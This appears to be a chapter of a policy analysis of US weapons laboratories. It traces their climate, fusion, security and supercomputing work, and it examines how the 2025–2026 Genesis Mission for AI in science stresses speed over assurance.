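Livermore scientists were modelling the atmosphere by the early 1960s. In 1989 DOE set up the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison at the laboratory. Research groups around the world had built climate models that gave different answers, and it was hard to tell why because each group ran its model differently.

The programme asked the groups to run the same experiment. In an early comparison, each group ran its model of the atmosphere with the sea temperatures and sea ice observed from 1979 to 1988. Livermore collected the results in a common format and checked them against weather records. An error shared by nearly all the models suggested a gap in the science rather than a fault in one model. From 1995 an international project extended the comparisons to models that also simulate the oceans, and its results became a main source for the United Nations'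 climate assessments.

In 2014 DOE began to build its own climate model, now called the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). Livermore leads the project, and Los Alamos, Sandia and several civilian laboratories contribute. DOE wanted a model that would run efficiently on its future supercomputers and could be used to answer questions important to the energy system, such as how much water will be available to cool power stations. The first version came out in 2018.

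The work suited people who knew how to write large codes and simulate moving fluids. Sandia's weapons computing was also used in climate modelling, according to Olmstead and Johnson. DOE has paid for the climate work for more than three decades, although the Trump administration has proposed deep cuts. The model comparisons are a small exception to the idea that sponsors neglect assurance, because they mainly show how far a model can be trusted.

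### LIFE, the fusion power station

Livermore was far more ambitious about energy. In 2008 it began designing a power station based on its giant fusion laser, the National Ignition Facility. Mike Dunne, who ran the project, called Laser Inertial Fusion Energy (LIFE), presented it in Livermore's magazine as the answer to a "national security challenge". In 2011 the magazine said that a demonstration plant could be producing 400 megawatts by the mid-2020s. LIFE spent more than $100 million in five years, according to *How is this different from the LIFE project?*, an account by Inertia, a fusion company that Dunne co-founded.

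The existing laser could fire once or twice a day. LIFE would have had to destroy 1.3 million fuel capsules a day, or 15 a second, according to Physics Today's *Livermore ends LIFE* (2014). It therefore needed a new kind of laser and a factory that could make precise capsules very cheaply.

By a rough calculation, each fuel capsule in a commercial laser fusion plant would have to cost much less than a dollar. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) estimated that each capsule would need to release about 100 times the energy that reached it. With a laser pulse of 2.2 megajoules, that is 220 megajoules, or about 61 kilowatt-hours of heat. A plant might turn that into 24 kilowatt-hours of electricity and use four of them to power the laser. At a wholesale price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, the remaining 20 would earn a dollar, which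 would also have to cover building and running the plant.

LIFE also depended on ignition, which Livermore had failed to achieve by its September 2012 deadline. A year later, its best shot produced fusion energy equal to about 1 percent of the laser's energy. The laboratory shelved LIFE soon afterwards, and its acting director, Bret Knapp, said the lab would concentrate on understanding ignition. He also said nobody would lose their job, which suggests that the staff did not depend on LIFE for work.

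Critics thought Livermore had promised too much. Robert McCrory, who ran a competing laser laboratory in Rochester, told Physics Today that overselling LIFE had done Livermore a disservice. In Laser Focus World's *2014 laser fusion budgets*, David Crandall, a former DOE official, called the laboratory's advocacy "a huge mistake" and said Congress had reacted badly to it. He said the delay in ignition was a crisis for energy but not for stewardship.

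Even if ignition had been achieved on schedule, it was unclear who would have funded the next stage. The National Research Council pointed out that NNSA, which funded the laser research, had no energy mission, and that no single DOE office was responsible for developing this kind of fusion power. It recommended starting a national programme only after ignition.

Livermore achieved ignition in December 2022. A year later DOE gave a team led by the laboratory $16 million over four years for fusion energy research (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). That is $4 million a year, about 1 percent of what the laser costs to run. Dunne and the physicist Annie Kritcher, who helped achieve ignition, have since co-founded Inertia, which plans a laser with more than four times the energy of Livermore's.

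### Homeland security and intelligence after 2001

The laboratories found much better customers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the following year, and the new department wanted help defending against biological and chemical attacks and protecting power grids and other infrastructure. It paid for a biodefence centre at Livermore, for example, and for a centre at Sandia and Los Alamos that simulates infrastructure failures. Intelligence agencies also spent considerably more at the laboratories, although the public figures are incomplete.

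Sandia went furthest in working for other agencies. Since the 1960s it had built sensors that detect nuclear explosions from space, and it supplied equipment for 23 defence satellites and 51 GPS satellites. It also developed a foam that neutralises chemical and biological agents. Sandia was the engineering laboratory, and more agencies could use its electronics, sensors and locks than could use plutonium pits. In 2013 outside work brought Sandia about $900 million, or 35 percent of its budget, and the share was still about 29 percent in 2025.

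The Department of Defense was the largest customer, providing $1.49 billion of the $2.43 billion that the 17 DOE laboratories earned from outside work in 2013. Most customers told the commission they were satisfied with the quality of the work, though many found the laboratories expensive and DOE's approval process slow. The Department of Homeland Security also complained that laboratories often paid too little attention to its deadlines, which were usually 18 to 24 months.

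New customers could also cut back. The Department of Homeland Security's spending at DOE laboratories fell from $472 million in 2009 to $278 million in 2013. Over the same period, spending by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises civilian reactors, fell from $80 million to $53 million. Officials mainly blamed tighter budgets, not poor work. The commission used the laboratories to analyse the risk and reliability of reactors, so there was a market for this kind of assurance, though a small one.

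### The argument over mission inflation

The National Academies approved of the change from nuclear weapons laboratories to broader "national security laboratories". Outside projects gave weapons scientists useful work and helped with recruitment, because people could test their ideas in ways that were no longer possible for warheads after nuclear testing ended. The Academies worried most that other agencies used the laboratories without helping to maintain them. In 2010 the departments of energy, defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence created a council to plan for the laboratories together, but none of them had to contribute money. By 2015 the commission's interviewees had little enthusiasm for the council.

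Some critics in these years thought that the laboratories and the officials above them had clung to nuclear weapons after the threats had changed. They thought the government should pay for faster, more varied security research.

Mello thought nearly the opposite. In his 2014 memo to the commission he argued that having two similar physics laboratories led to "entrepreneurial mission inflation", in which each looked for new things to do. He wanted to remove "boutique science" and thought LDRD was too large and perhaps entirely unjustified. He also dismissed a 2013 National Academy of Sciences study of the laboratories as worthless and said the laboratories had lobbied the committee that wrote it. But by his own figures, most of the inflation was in the weapons programme. He wanted to cut only about $100 million from energy and science at Los Alamos, compared with $750 million from Weapons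 Activities.

The commission repeated the Galvin panel's phrase about "excessive scrambling" for new missions and found that laboratories could become secretive when they competed for money. Ten of them had worked separately on the electricity grid, perhaps for as long as a decade, before DOE organised a joint programme. Even so, the commission wanted more LDRD and easier contracts with other agencies, because it thought some duplication helps in the early stages of research. DOE largely agreed with the commission's findings, according to *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016).

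### Why some missions lasted

Weapons skills helped the laboratories enter all of these fields, but they do not explain which missions survived. LIFE, which had the closest connection to weapons research, lasted five years, while climate modelling has lasted for decades despite a looser connection.

Whether work had a paying customer with a continuing need better explains whether it lasted. Defence and intelligence agencies kept buying sensors, satellite equipment and analysis, and DOE's science programme kept paying for climate models. LIFE had industrial partners and its laboratory's enthusiastic support, but no government office was responsible for building fusion power stations. In genetics the need lasted, but the customers had much of the work done elsewhere.

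Political favour had more effect on the size of a mission. Homeland security work grew quickly after 2001 and shrank when budgets tightened. Sandia's biology programme grew steadily without becoming a national cause, but after about two decades it made up perhaps a fifteenth of the laboratory's outside work.

The premise that the weapons mission is not enough therefore holds mainly for Sandia, which could not have lost a third of its income without losing many of its staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, outside work and LDRD helped keep specialists when budgets were tight, but most of the LDRD money came from DOE's own programmes. None of the three could rely on outside customers for major new facilities, which still depended on DOE, and above all on the weapons programme.

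## Supercomputing from weapons codes to exascale

The weapons programme has bought new supercomputers more regularly than any other kind of major facility, and it initially had an unusually clear technical reason for doing so. In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, calculated that simulating a warhead well enough without nuclear tests would require a computer that could perform 167 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Livermore's fastest computer at the time could perform 13.7 billion.

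DOE set a target of 100 trillion calculations per second and started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to reach it. The programme continues as Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC). If the laboratories take on the work that the weapons require, this should be easiest to see in supercomputing, because the requirement was written down before DOE bought the machines.

### Why ending the tests raised the demand for computing

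*Delivering Insight* (Larzelere 2009), a history that Livermore commissioned from one of ASCI's early leaders, faults the old codes because designers had fitted many of the numbers in them to test results. Most of the codes also worked in only one or two dimensions, so they treated a weapon as symmetrical. A crack on one side or a fire that heats one end breaks that symmetry. James Peery, describing the programme at Los Alamos, said the new codes had to handle, for example, an unexpected change that inspectors find inside a weapon and the many positions in which a weapon might lie in a fire.

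Christensen and McMillan started with boosting, the stage in which a little fusion fuel increases the energy of the primary. Simulating it in two dimensions took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time. They expected that adding a third dimension would multiply the work by 1,000, and that replacing the fitted numbers with better physics would multiply it by another 100. They wanted each answer within 100 hours, so that analysts would still remember what they had asked.

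500 hours × 1,000 × 100 = 50 million Cray hours

50 million hours ÷ 100 hours = 500,000 Crays

500,000 × 333 million operations a second ≈ 167 trillion operations a second

Finer grids need much more computation for a similar reason. A code divides the weapon into small cells and calculates what happens in each one over a series of short time steps. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number in each of three directions, so there are eight times as many. The time steps also have to be about half as long, because the calculation becomes unreliable if a shock wave can cross more than about one cell in a step. With twice as many steps, the total work is sixteen times greater, and a grid ten times finer needs 10,000 times the work.

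Scientists also have to repeat a simulation with different inputs to find out how uncertain the answer is. If one run takes a day, the same run on a grid twice as fine takes 16 days, and 200 such runs take almost nine years.

Christensen and McMillan thought that 100 trillion operations a second would cross an important threshold. At that speed, simulations could use a grid fine enough for scientists to tell whether a strange result came from errors in the calculation or from physics they had not known about. DOE was therefore buying faster computers so that it could be more confident in the results.

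It was also in a hurry, because it wanted scientists with test experience to check the new codes before retiring. According to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998), it wanted the computer by 2004, ten years before the industry planned to build one that fast.

### From ASCI Red to El Capitan

No single processor could come close to the target, so ASCI linked thousands of cheap ones, of the kind used in personal computers, and gave each a piece of the problem. Programmers had to rewrite many of the weapons codes from scratch for these machines.

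Nine of the companies that might build ASCI's supercomputers presented their plans at a DOE workshop in September 1994. By the following March, nearly all had gone out of business, were short of money or earned most of their income from other products. ASCI therefore had to help the industry survive as well as buy from it.

Congress gave ASCI $85 million for fiscal 1996, nearly twice what President Clinton had requested, and the budget reached $747 million in 2001. Clinton went to Los Alamos in early 1998 to promote the programme and asked for $517 million for the next fiscal year, as Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004* (1998) reported. ASCI spent $5.2 billion over its first decade. According to Larzelere, about 15 percent of that went on computers and more than 80 percent paid for people.

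A teraflop is a trillion operations a second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Speed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | 1.07 teraflops | $50 million |
| ASC Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 teraflops (peak) | $290 million with BlueGene/L |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 360 teraflops (peak) | included above |
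| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1.03 petaflops | over $100 million |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 1.74 exaflops | $600 million |

The peak figures are theoretical maximums. The others are results on Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a huge set of equations. The joint price of Purple and BlueGene/L comes from Tech Monitor.

Purple met the target in October 2005, a year later than DOE had projected in 1998. The machine was in Livermore, but scientists at all three laboratories could run secret weapons codes on it.

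Roadrunner was the first computer to pass a petaflop. IBM built it from ordinary processors and a version of the PlayStation 3's chip, which did most of the arithmetic. It was hard to program and used a lot of electricity, and Los Alamos shut it down in 2013, but later machines kept the idea of giving most of the arithmetic to a specialised chip.

El Capitan is about 1.6 million times as fast as ASCI Red. If Livermore used all of the added speed to refine a three-dimensional grid, the cells would be only about 36 times narrower.

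### The Exascale Computing Project

In 2016 DOE began the Exascale Computing Project to prepare software, scientists and American computer companies for machines of El Capitan's class. The project lasted seven years and cost $1.8 billion, according to its *Foundations to National Progress*. DOE bought the computers separately.

NNSA and DOE's Office of Science ran the project together, but most of its applications were civilian. Diachin's final report as project director, *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (2024), lists targets for 21 science and energy applications and four from NNSA. One team developed a version of the climate model E3SM that represents clouds in more detail. Others simulated wind farms, small nuclear reactors and fusion plasmas. The electricity team wrote software that can examine thousands of possible failures on the western American grid to help operators plan for storms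 and cyberattacks.

DOE required 11 of the 25 applications to improve their performance at least fiftyfold, and ten did. The other 14, ten civilian and four from NNSA, had to run a difficult problem on an exascale machine. Nine of the civilian applications and three of NNSA's succeeded, according to *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe 2025). Douglas Kothe led the project for most of its duration and is now Sandia's chief research officer.

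Heroux (2023), in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools*, reports that the project supported about 1,000 people at a time, about 250 of whom worked on 70 shared software libraries and tools. Berkeley Lab says nearly 3,000 people received money from the project at some point. DOE funded the project as it would the construction of a building, with milestones, a fixed scope and an end date. Kothe thinks Congress and the White House budget office liked this because they could see what they were getting.

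The project was less good for the staff. At the start, DOE moved a large sum out of the Office of Science's computing research division, which disrupted the work of many people there. The project's leaders later asked for permanent funding like ASC's, and in 2020 an advisory committee recommended a lasting programme to maintain the software and keep the workforce. According to Kothe, the project finished with "no formal next phase".

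Some of the software now has other support. DOE and private companies maintain E4S, a collection of more than 100 packages tested together, and a new foundation supports high-performance software more generally. Many of the scientists have moved into senior jobs in laboratories, universities and companies. ASC's weapons codes never faced such a gap in support, because the directors still had to assess the warheads every year.

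### How simulation machines became AI machines

Companies designed graphics processors (GPUs) to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. A simulation does much the same with its cells. Training a neural network is similar, because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Livermore's Sierra, which opened in 2018, used NVIDIA GPUs, and the exascale project trained more than 1,000 researchers to program such chips.

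Simulations and neural networks differ mainly in the precision they need. Simulations normally store each number in 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits, because rounding errors can accumulate over many steps. Neural networks work well with much less precise numbers, often 16 bits or fewer. A 16-bit number has only three or four reliable digits, but it takes a quarter of the memory and needs much simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more of them every second.

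In May 2024 Aurora, an exascale machine at the civilian Argonne laboratory, reached 1.01 exaflops at full precision and 10.6 exaflops on a test that allows lower precision for most of the work. Diachin called the second figure "AI performance" and Aurora the fastest machine of its kind. DOE had acquired some of the world's most powerful AI computers largely by buying machines for simulation.

Kothe says the exascale project arguably spent less than 5 percent of its money on AI. He and his colleagues needed six months to persuade their sponsors to start any formal AI work. They then gave eight laboratories $500,000 each and told them to choose a leader among themselves. Laboratory scientists were asking for AI money before Washington wanted to spend it, as we would expect from the survival incentive. But the $4 million total was tiny for a project of that size, and Kothe says the aim was to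 help with simulations they were already running.

Simulations can also produce training data for AI. By the end of March 2024, four teams had tried this on Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge. One team used detailed wind simulations to train surrogate models that predict the changing forces on turbine blades. A fusion team wanted a surrogate fast enough to warn of a sudden loss of control in a plasma, and planned to test it on a working experiment. A climate team used machine learning to tune the few parameters that describe clouds.

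The fourth team was looking for materials that could survive inside ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Quantum physics calculations give accurate forces between atoms, but they are too slow for more than a small group of atoms. The team's software ran a set of these calculations, trained a model to predict the forces, and then used the model to simulate far larger pieces of metal. It could train an accurate model of a tungsten alloy in a day without human help, a task that had previously taken weeks.

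The simulations then took four days on Frontier, and the team advertised the time it had saved. The simulations indicated that helium from the fusion reaction would make the tungsten porous and cancel the benefit of adding zirconium carbide.

Surrogates don't remove the need for large computers, because somebody still has to run the detailed simulations behind them.

### Venado, Mission and Vision

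Los Alamos National Laboratory installed the supercomputer Venado in early 2024. Its chips combine an ordinary processor with a GPU and can handle both simulation and AI. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said in its *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* that the machine would speed up the use of AI in national security and basic research.

In October 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two successor supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with NVIDIA chips. Mission will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current weapons machine, and do only classified work. Vision will be used for unclassified research. HPE (2025) described both machines as part of a $370 million DOE investment, though the money depends on Congress. A third machine, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's LDRD projects.

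None of the three is in operation yet. Los Alamos first expected Mission and Vision to be running in 2027. The laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), published in July, gives 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment. The first processor has arrived for testing, and the laboratory planned to receive Starlight, the first part of Mission, before the end of 2026.

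The laboratory expects each CPU in the new machines to be over three times as fast as one in Crossroads, and each GPU to have over twelve times the AI performance of one in Venado. The baselines differ, but the gap suggests that chip makers are putting more of their effort into AI. DOE was a dominant customer for supercomputers in the 1990s and could help decide what companies built, but AI companies now buy far more chips than the laboratories do.

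Weapons codes still affect the design. They often jump around in memory in ways that GPUs handle badly, so Los Alamos worked with NVIDIA on processors with faster access to memory. NVIDIA says Mission will have 2,300 of these processors without GPUs attached. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reported that the company emphasised full-precision arithmetic as well as AI when it promoted the chips to scientists.

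### Which machines did the weapons need?

The 100-teraflop target is the easiest to defend as a technical requirement. Los Alamos and Sandia independently checked the calculation behind it and agreed with it. The calculation used round numbers as multipliers, though, and Christensen and McMillan admitted that later research would probably revise the answer both up and down.

People at Livermore and DOE had other reasons to want a large computing programme. In late 1992, soon after the last US nuclear test, Christensen proposed a "Numerical Test Site", a name chosen to share its initials with the Nevada Test Site. He promised better weapons simulations, but also help for car makers and a way of "maintaining LLNL's unique role in the nation". Victor Reis of DOE told Larzelere that "the first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories". He said the test ban gave him the reason, and he saw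 big experiments and big computers as the way to do it.

DOE headquarters seems to have pushed harder for ASCI than the laboratories' own leaders did. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, recalled being "very skeptical" because the approach was so new and some recent computers had disappointed the laboratory. In January 1995 Gil Weigand, ASCI's first head, told the laboratories' three computing directors that DOE would buy the world's first teraflop machine, which left two of them in shock.

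That machine, ASCI Red, had only a hundredth of the speed that Christensen and McMillan thought necessary. It was useful practice, and Sandia used it for surety work, simulating accidents involving weapon shipping containers. Larzelere also calls it an important symbol. His chapter on the next two machines, one each for Livermore and Los Alamos, is subtitled "Keeping the Industry Viable". By 2003 the Bush administration was promising to ensure that further growth in the programme met specific stockpile needs and avoided unneeded duplication.

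The early plans also put too little money into checking the codes. Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that they are the right equations. ASCI gave this work its own part of the programme only in 1997, after discussions with weapons scientists and engineers convinced managers that it needed more money. This supports the view that professional culture matters, since the people who had to rely on the answers asked for more checking. It also suggests that sponsors thought of speed first, even in a programme meant to provide confidence.

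Technical need explains the later machines less well because it could justify almost any of them. Making a grid twice as fine takes sixteen times the work, so weapons scientists can always use a faster computer. The 100-teraflop target was the speed at which they expected to be able to separate errors from physics, but an exaflop was mainly the next round number, and several countries were trying to reach it.

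The Exascale Computing Project's official aims included the health of the American supercomputer industry and international leadership. When the project began, Chinese machines had led the world ranking since 2013, so the main competitor was fairly clearly China. The order of the purchases also suggests that stewardship was not the main reason for exascale computing. Frontier, for civilian science, opened in 2022, and Aurora also came before El Capitan, the only one of the three for nuclear weapons. Kothe wants another round of government investment in computer companies, "now more than ever with AI and quantum".

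El Capitan is easier to defend as a purchase for stockpile stewardship, because Livermore needed a replacement for Sierra and the machine moved to classified weapons work after a short period of open science.

Mission likewise replaces an ageing weapons machine, but NNSA has mostly promoted it for other reasons. In the Los Alamos announcement, NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, linked Mission and Vision to American leadership in the "global AI race", though he also mentioned safe and reliable security. In its own announcement, NNSA (2025) spoke of "speed, scale, and impact". By July 2026, NNSA (2026) was promising to cut the time for a discovery "from months to minutes", and Williams was tying the machines to the Genesis Mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026). Vision and Veritas will be used for unclassified research and will not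 be used directly to certify warheads.

The premise that sponsors pay more readily for speed and new capability therefore fits the recent purchases better than the early ones. In the 1990s DOE could say how much speed it needed and what that speed would allow it to check, whereas officials mostly present the speed of the newest machines as the benefit itself.

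## AI for science and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, extends the promise of speed from supercomputers to research in general. Its home page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), lists new partnerships and capabilities and gives their purpose: "All to accelerate scientific discovery." If the laboratories' AI money comes with demands for speed, those demands should be easy to find in this programme.

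### Where the idea came from

Scientists at DOE's laboratories had wanted such a programme for years. In 2019 three civilian laboratories, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, organised a series of "town hall" meetings on AI, which more than 1,000 people attended. The resulting report, *AI for Science* (2020), described what AI might do over the next decade in many fields of research. The weapons laboratories were more prominent in the next round, a set of workshops in 2022 that led to a 2023 report on AI for science, energy and security. Its lead authors included scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, as well as Douglas Kothe, who had led the Exascale Computing Project.

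In July 2024 DOE proposed a programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Its four main parts were preparing DOE's scientific data for training AI, building the computers, building safe and trustworthy models, and applying them to DOE's missions. A Senate bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress did not pass it.

Genesis has much the same ingredients, but the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention FASST or the earlier reports. It presents the mission as a continuation of Trump's AI Action Plan. DOE announced its first $320 million of awards within three weeks of the order, and most of the projects were at national laboratories, according to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. DOE must have prepared many of them beforehand. Some of the money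 came from the tax and spending law that Congress had passed that summer, which also gave NNSA $115 million for AI.

The laboratories' scientists proposed the substance of Genesis well before the White House adopted it, although neither the order nor DOE's announcement credits a laboratory with suggesting the mission itself. This partly fits the survival incentive, since the laboratories sought the work before Washington did. But the weapons budget was growing throughout these years and the civilian laboratories started the campaign, so a shortage of weapons money does not explain it. The laboratories' computer scientists were more immediately worried because the Exascale Computing Project was ending and had no successor.

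The failure of FASST also fits the Office of Technology Assessment's account of Oak Ridge in the 1960s. The laboratories had a detailed plan and many supporters, but the effort remained fairly small until a president wanted it.

### What the order requires

The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect DOE's supercomputers, commercial cloud computers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. DOE is to use the data to train foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. It is also to build AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps.

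In a search for a new alloy, for example, an agent might suggest a recipe and use a model to predict the alloy's strength. A robotic laboratory would then make and test a sample, and the result would go back into the training data before the agent suggested the next recipe. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission and a former head of IBM's research division, calls this a "closed-loop system".

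Trump gave DOE less than a year to show that the platform could work.

| Days after the order | Date | DOE's task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities |
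| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 365 | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

All of this depends on money from Congress, since a president cannot fund a programme by executive order. Trump also told DOE to write standard agreements for working with companies. One of the options he named was the CRADA, the main type of agreement used in the 1990s partnerships.

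The Department of Energy (DOE) press release *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), issued the same day as the order, promised to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This is the best-known goal, but it is not in the order. Four days later, in *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) set a five-year deadline for DOE's own laboratories. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year, and doubling in five requires about 15 percent.

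Success is hard to define. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 experiments a year and ten lead to useful results. With AI it completes 200 for the same money, but still only ten are useful. DOE would see productivity double if it counted experiments, but no gain if it counted useful results. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a think tank that favours faster innovation, urges Congress to insist on clearer goals and then support the mission.

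In an interview for Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil described some goals that are easier to check: quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 newly trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

### The weapons laboratories' part

NNSA responded to the order within a week, on 1 December 2025, by asking AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks how they could help it build and run AI on classified networks, prepare its data and develop its models. The request offered no contracts. NNSA (2025) said its part of the mission included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and improving efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also hoped to develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering.

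In February 2026 DOE published *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of 26 challenges. Most are civilian, such as cheaper buildings, better forecasts of water supply and the search for new particles, but eight belong to NNSA.

| NNSA challenge | Speed, cost or output | Quality or assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Materials for weapons | New ways to purify plutonium in days instead of months | Safer and more reliable materials |
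| Nuclear emergencies | Response in hours instead of days | Fewer false alarms |
| Historic records | About a tenth of the manual cataloguing | Consistent data |
| Experimental facilities | More experiments and fewer costly physical tests | Higher confidence in results |
| Weapon design and production | New weapons in a fraction of the usual time and cost | Traceable decisions |
| Nonproliferation | Warnings in near real time | Confidence scores for the evidence |
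| Safety rules and paperwork | Planning and documentation time cut by over 50 percent | Safety standards maintained |
| Nuclear forensics | No more waits of several days for results | More accurate attribution |

The design and production challenge is the closest to the laboratories' original work. At present, a laboratory designs a part and passes it to a factory, which may find that it cannot make the part as drawn. The two sites then exchange revisions, a process DOE calls slow and inefficient. NNSA wants a shared computer model of the weapon and the factories so that an AI system can test a design and how to make it together.

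In the materials challenge, NNSA wants sensors and AI to find flaws while a factory is making a material, which would reduce the need to test finished samples. Testing fewer samples gives weaker evidence that a batch is sound. At 95 percent confidence, 300 tests without a failure show that at most about 1 percent of the batch is faulty, while 30 such tests show only that at most about 10 percent is. The sensors and the model have to provide the missing evidence, so engineers must first check how often they miss a flaw.

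The safety challenge would speed up safety paperwork by using language models to read the rules, prepare safety analyses and write work plans. In the document, DOE calls the present rules "mostly well-intended" but too slow for NNSA's production schedule. It promises to keep human experts in charge and to record every decision the system makes.

Gil expanded the list of challenges to 33 in July 2026 and reorganised several of the national security ones, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

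The first large competition for Genesis money was mainly for civilian work. In March DOE offered $293 million, and NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*, a university's summary of the call, lists six sponsoring offices, none of them NNSA. On 22 July DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 winning projects, of which universities would lead 168 and DOE's laboratories 87. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a group led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to halve both the development time and the operating cost of nuclear reactors.

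Los Alamos leads seven Genesis Mission projects and Sandia leads six, none of them about warheads. The Los Alamos projects include an autonomous system for qualifying nuclear fuel, a model of how rock fractures underground, and a way to predict when metal in a fusion reactor will fail, according to the laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026). Sandia's include a tool for mapping mineral deposits during drilling and an AI system that helps scientists test theories against evidence, according to its *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Livermore was among the laboratories that won awards for nuclear or fusion research.

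An initial award is worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, according to Almeida (2026), *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, a post on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. If all 13 projects are of this kind, they would bring the two laboratories less than $10 million in total, and Los Alamos's seven would come to less than a thousandth of its annual budget.

In October DOE made 12 larger awards totaling $159 million. The leaders include Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lawrence Berkeley, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day, 11 companies promised the mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, with the largest share, $1 billion, coming from NVIDIA, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools,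 compute credits*.

### Aires Tide

NNSA's most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle announced on 24 June 2026. NNSA (2026) called it the "first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform. The three weapons laboratories developed it with the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. They used AI, the supercomputers Venado and El Capitan, and 3D printing. In May scientists dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet (about 9,750 metres) over an Army range in Utah. NNSA said both tests were successful and that the data would help improve later vehicles made in the same way.

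NNSA also said the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing", but it gave no price or schedule for Aires Tide and did not name a conventional vehicle for comparison. The comparison might be with a real earlier vehicle, or with an estimate of what this one would have cost by older methods. An estimate is easier to get wrong, particularly when the people making it want the new method to look good.

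A cost ratio also depends on which costs it includes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a conventional vehicle would have cost $15 million and Aires Tide cost $1 million. If the second figure leaves out $2 million of supercomputer time, the full cost is $3 million and the ratio falls from 15 to 5. Supercomputer time is expensive, but an estimate might omit it because the laboratories had already paid for the machines.

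It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI, because NNSA's announcement did not name an AI model or say which decisions the AI had made. Much of the saving may have come from the printers. Printing is especially cheap for a single prototype because there is no need to make moulds or special tools first, but this advantage usually shrinks when a factory makes hundreds of copies.

Even if design and prototyping became seven times faster, a whole warhead programme might speed up much less. Suppose a programme takes 12 years, with three spent on design and prototypes and nine on testing, certification and production. Making the first part seven times faster would cut it from three years to about five months, but the whole programme would still take about nine and a half years, only about 1.3 times as fast as before. To do much better, NNSA would also have to shorten testing and certification,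 the stages that produce confidence in the weapon.

Two successful drops are weak evidence of reliability, since at 95 percent confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 78 percent. That was enough for a first prototype, which only had to show that the method could produce something that flew. But the figures NNSA chose to publish were about cost and time, which makes Aires Tide a clear case of acceleration.

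### What the sponsors measure

Trump's Genesis Mission order lists five broad intended results: faster discovery, stronger national security, American dominance in energy, a more productive workforce and a higher return on research spending. Three of these are about speed or output, and none is about assurance. The order's detailed security rules are meant to keep data away from unauthorised people. DOE's annual report must cover the platform's condition, its users and the research results, among other things, but the order does not require DOE to measure how often the AI is wrong.

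DOE came closer to stating assurance as a goal in its press release, where it promised systems to "ensure the safety and reliability" of the nuclear stockpile. In the same sentence, it also promised faster development of materials for defence.

Nearly all the numerical targets in the 26 challenges are for time, cost or output. DOE wants to develop reactors at least twice as fast, make electricity grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, and bring new materials to market in months or a few years instead of decades. The only numerical target for reliability is an improvement of at least 10 percent in the cost and reliability of electricity. A few challenges have main aims other than speed, including better forecasts in the one on water and, in the two on quantum technology, doing things that nobody can do yet.

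NNSA's challenges require safeguards, such as uncertainty estimates, records for auditors and tests by people trying to make the system fail. But six of the eight introduce their requirements with the phrase "To accelerate progress, we must", and a seventh uses "To move faster safely". DOE treats the safeguards as a condition for using AI quickly and gives no target for how well they should work.

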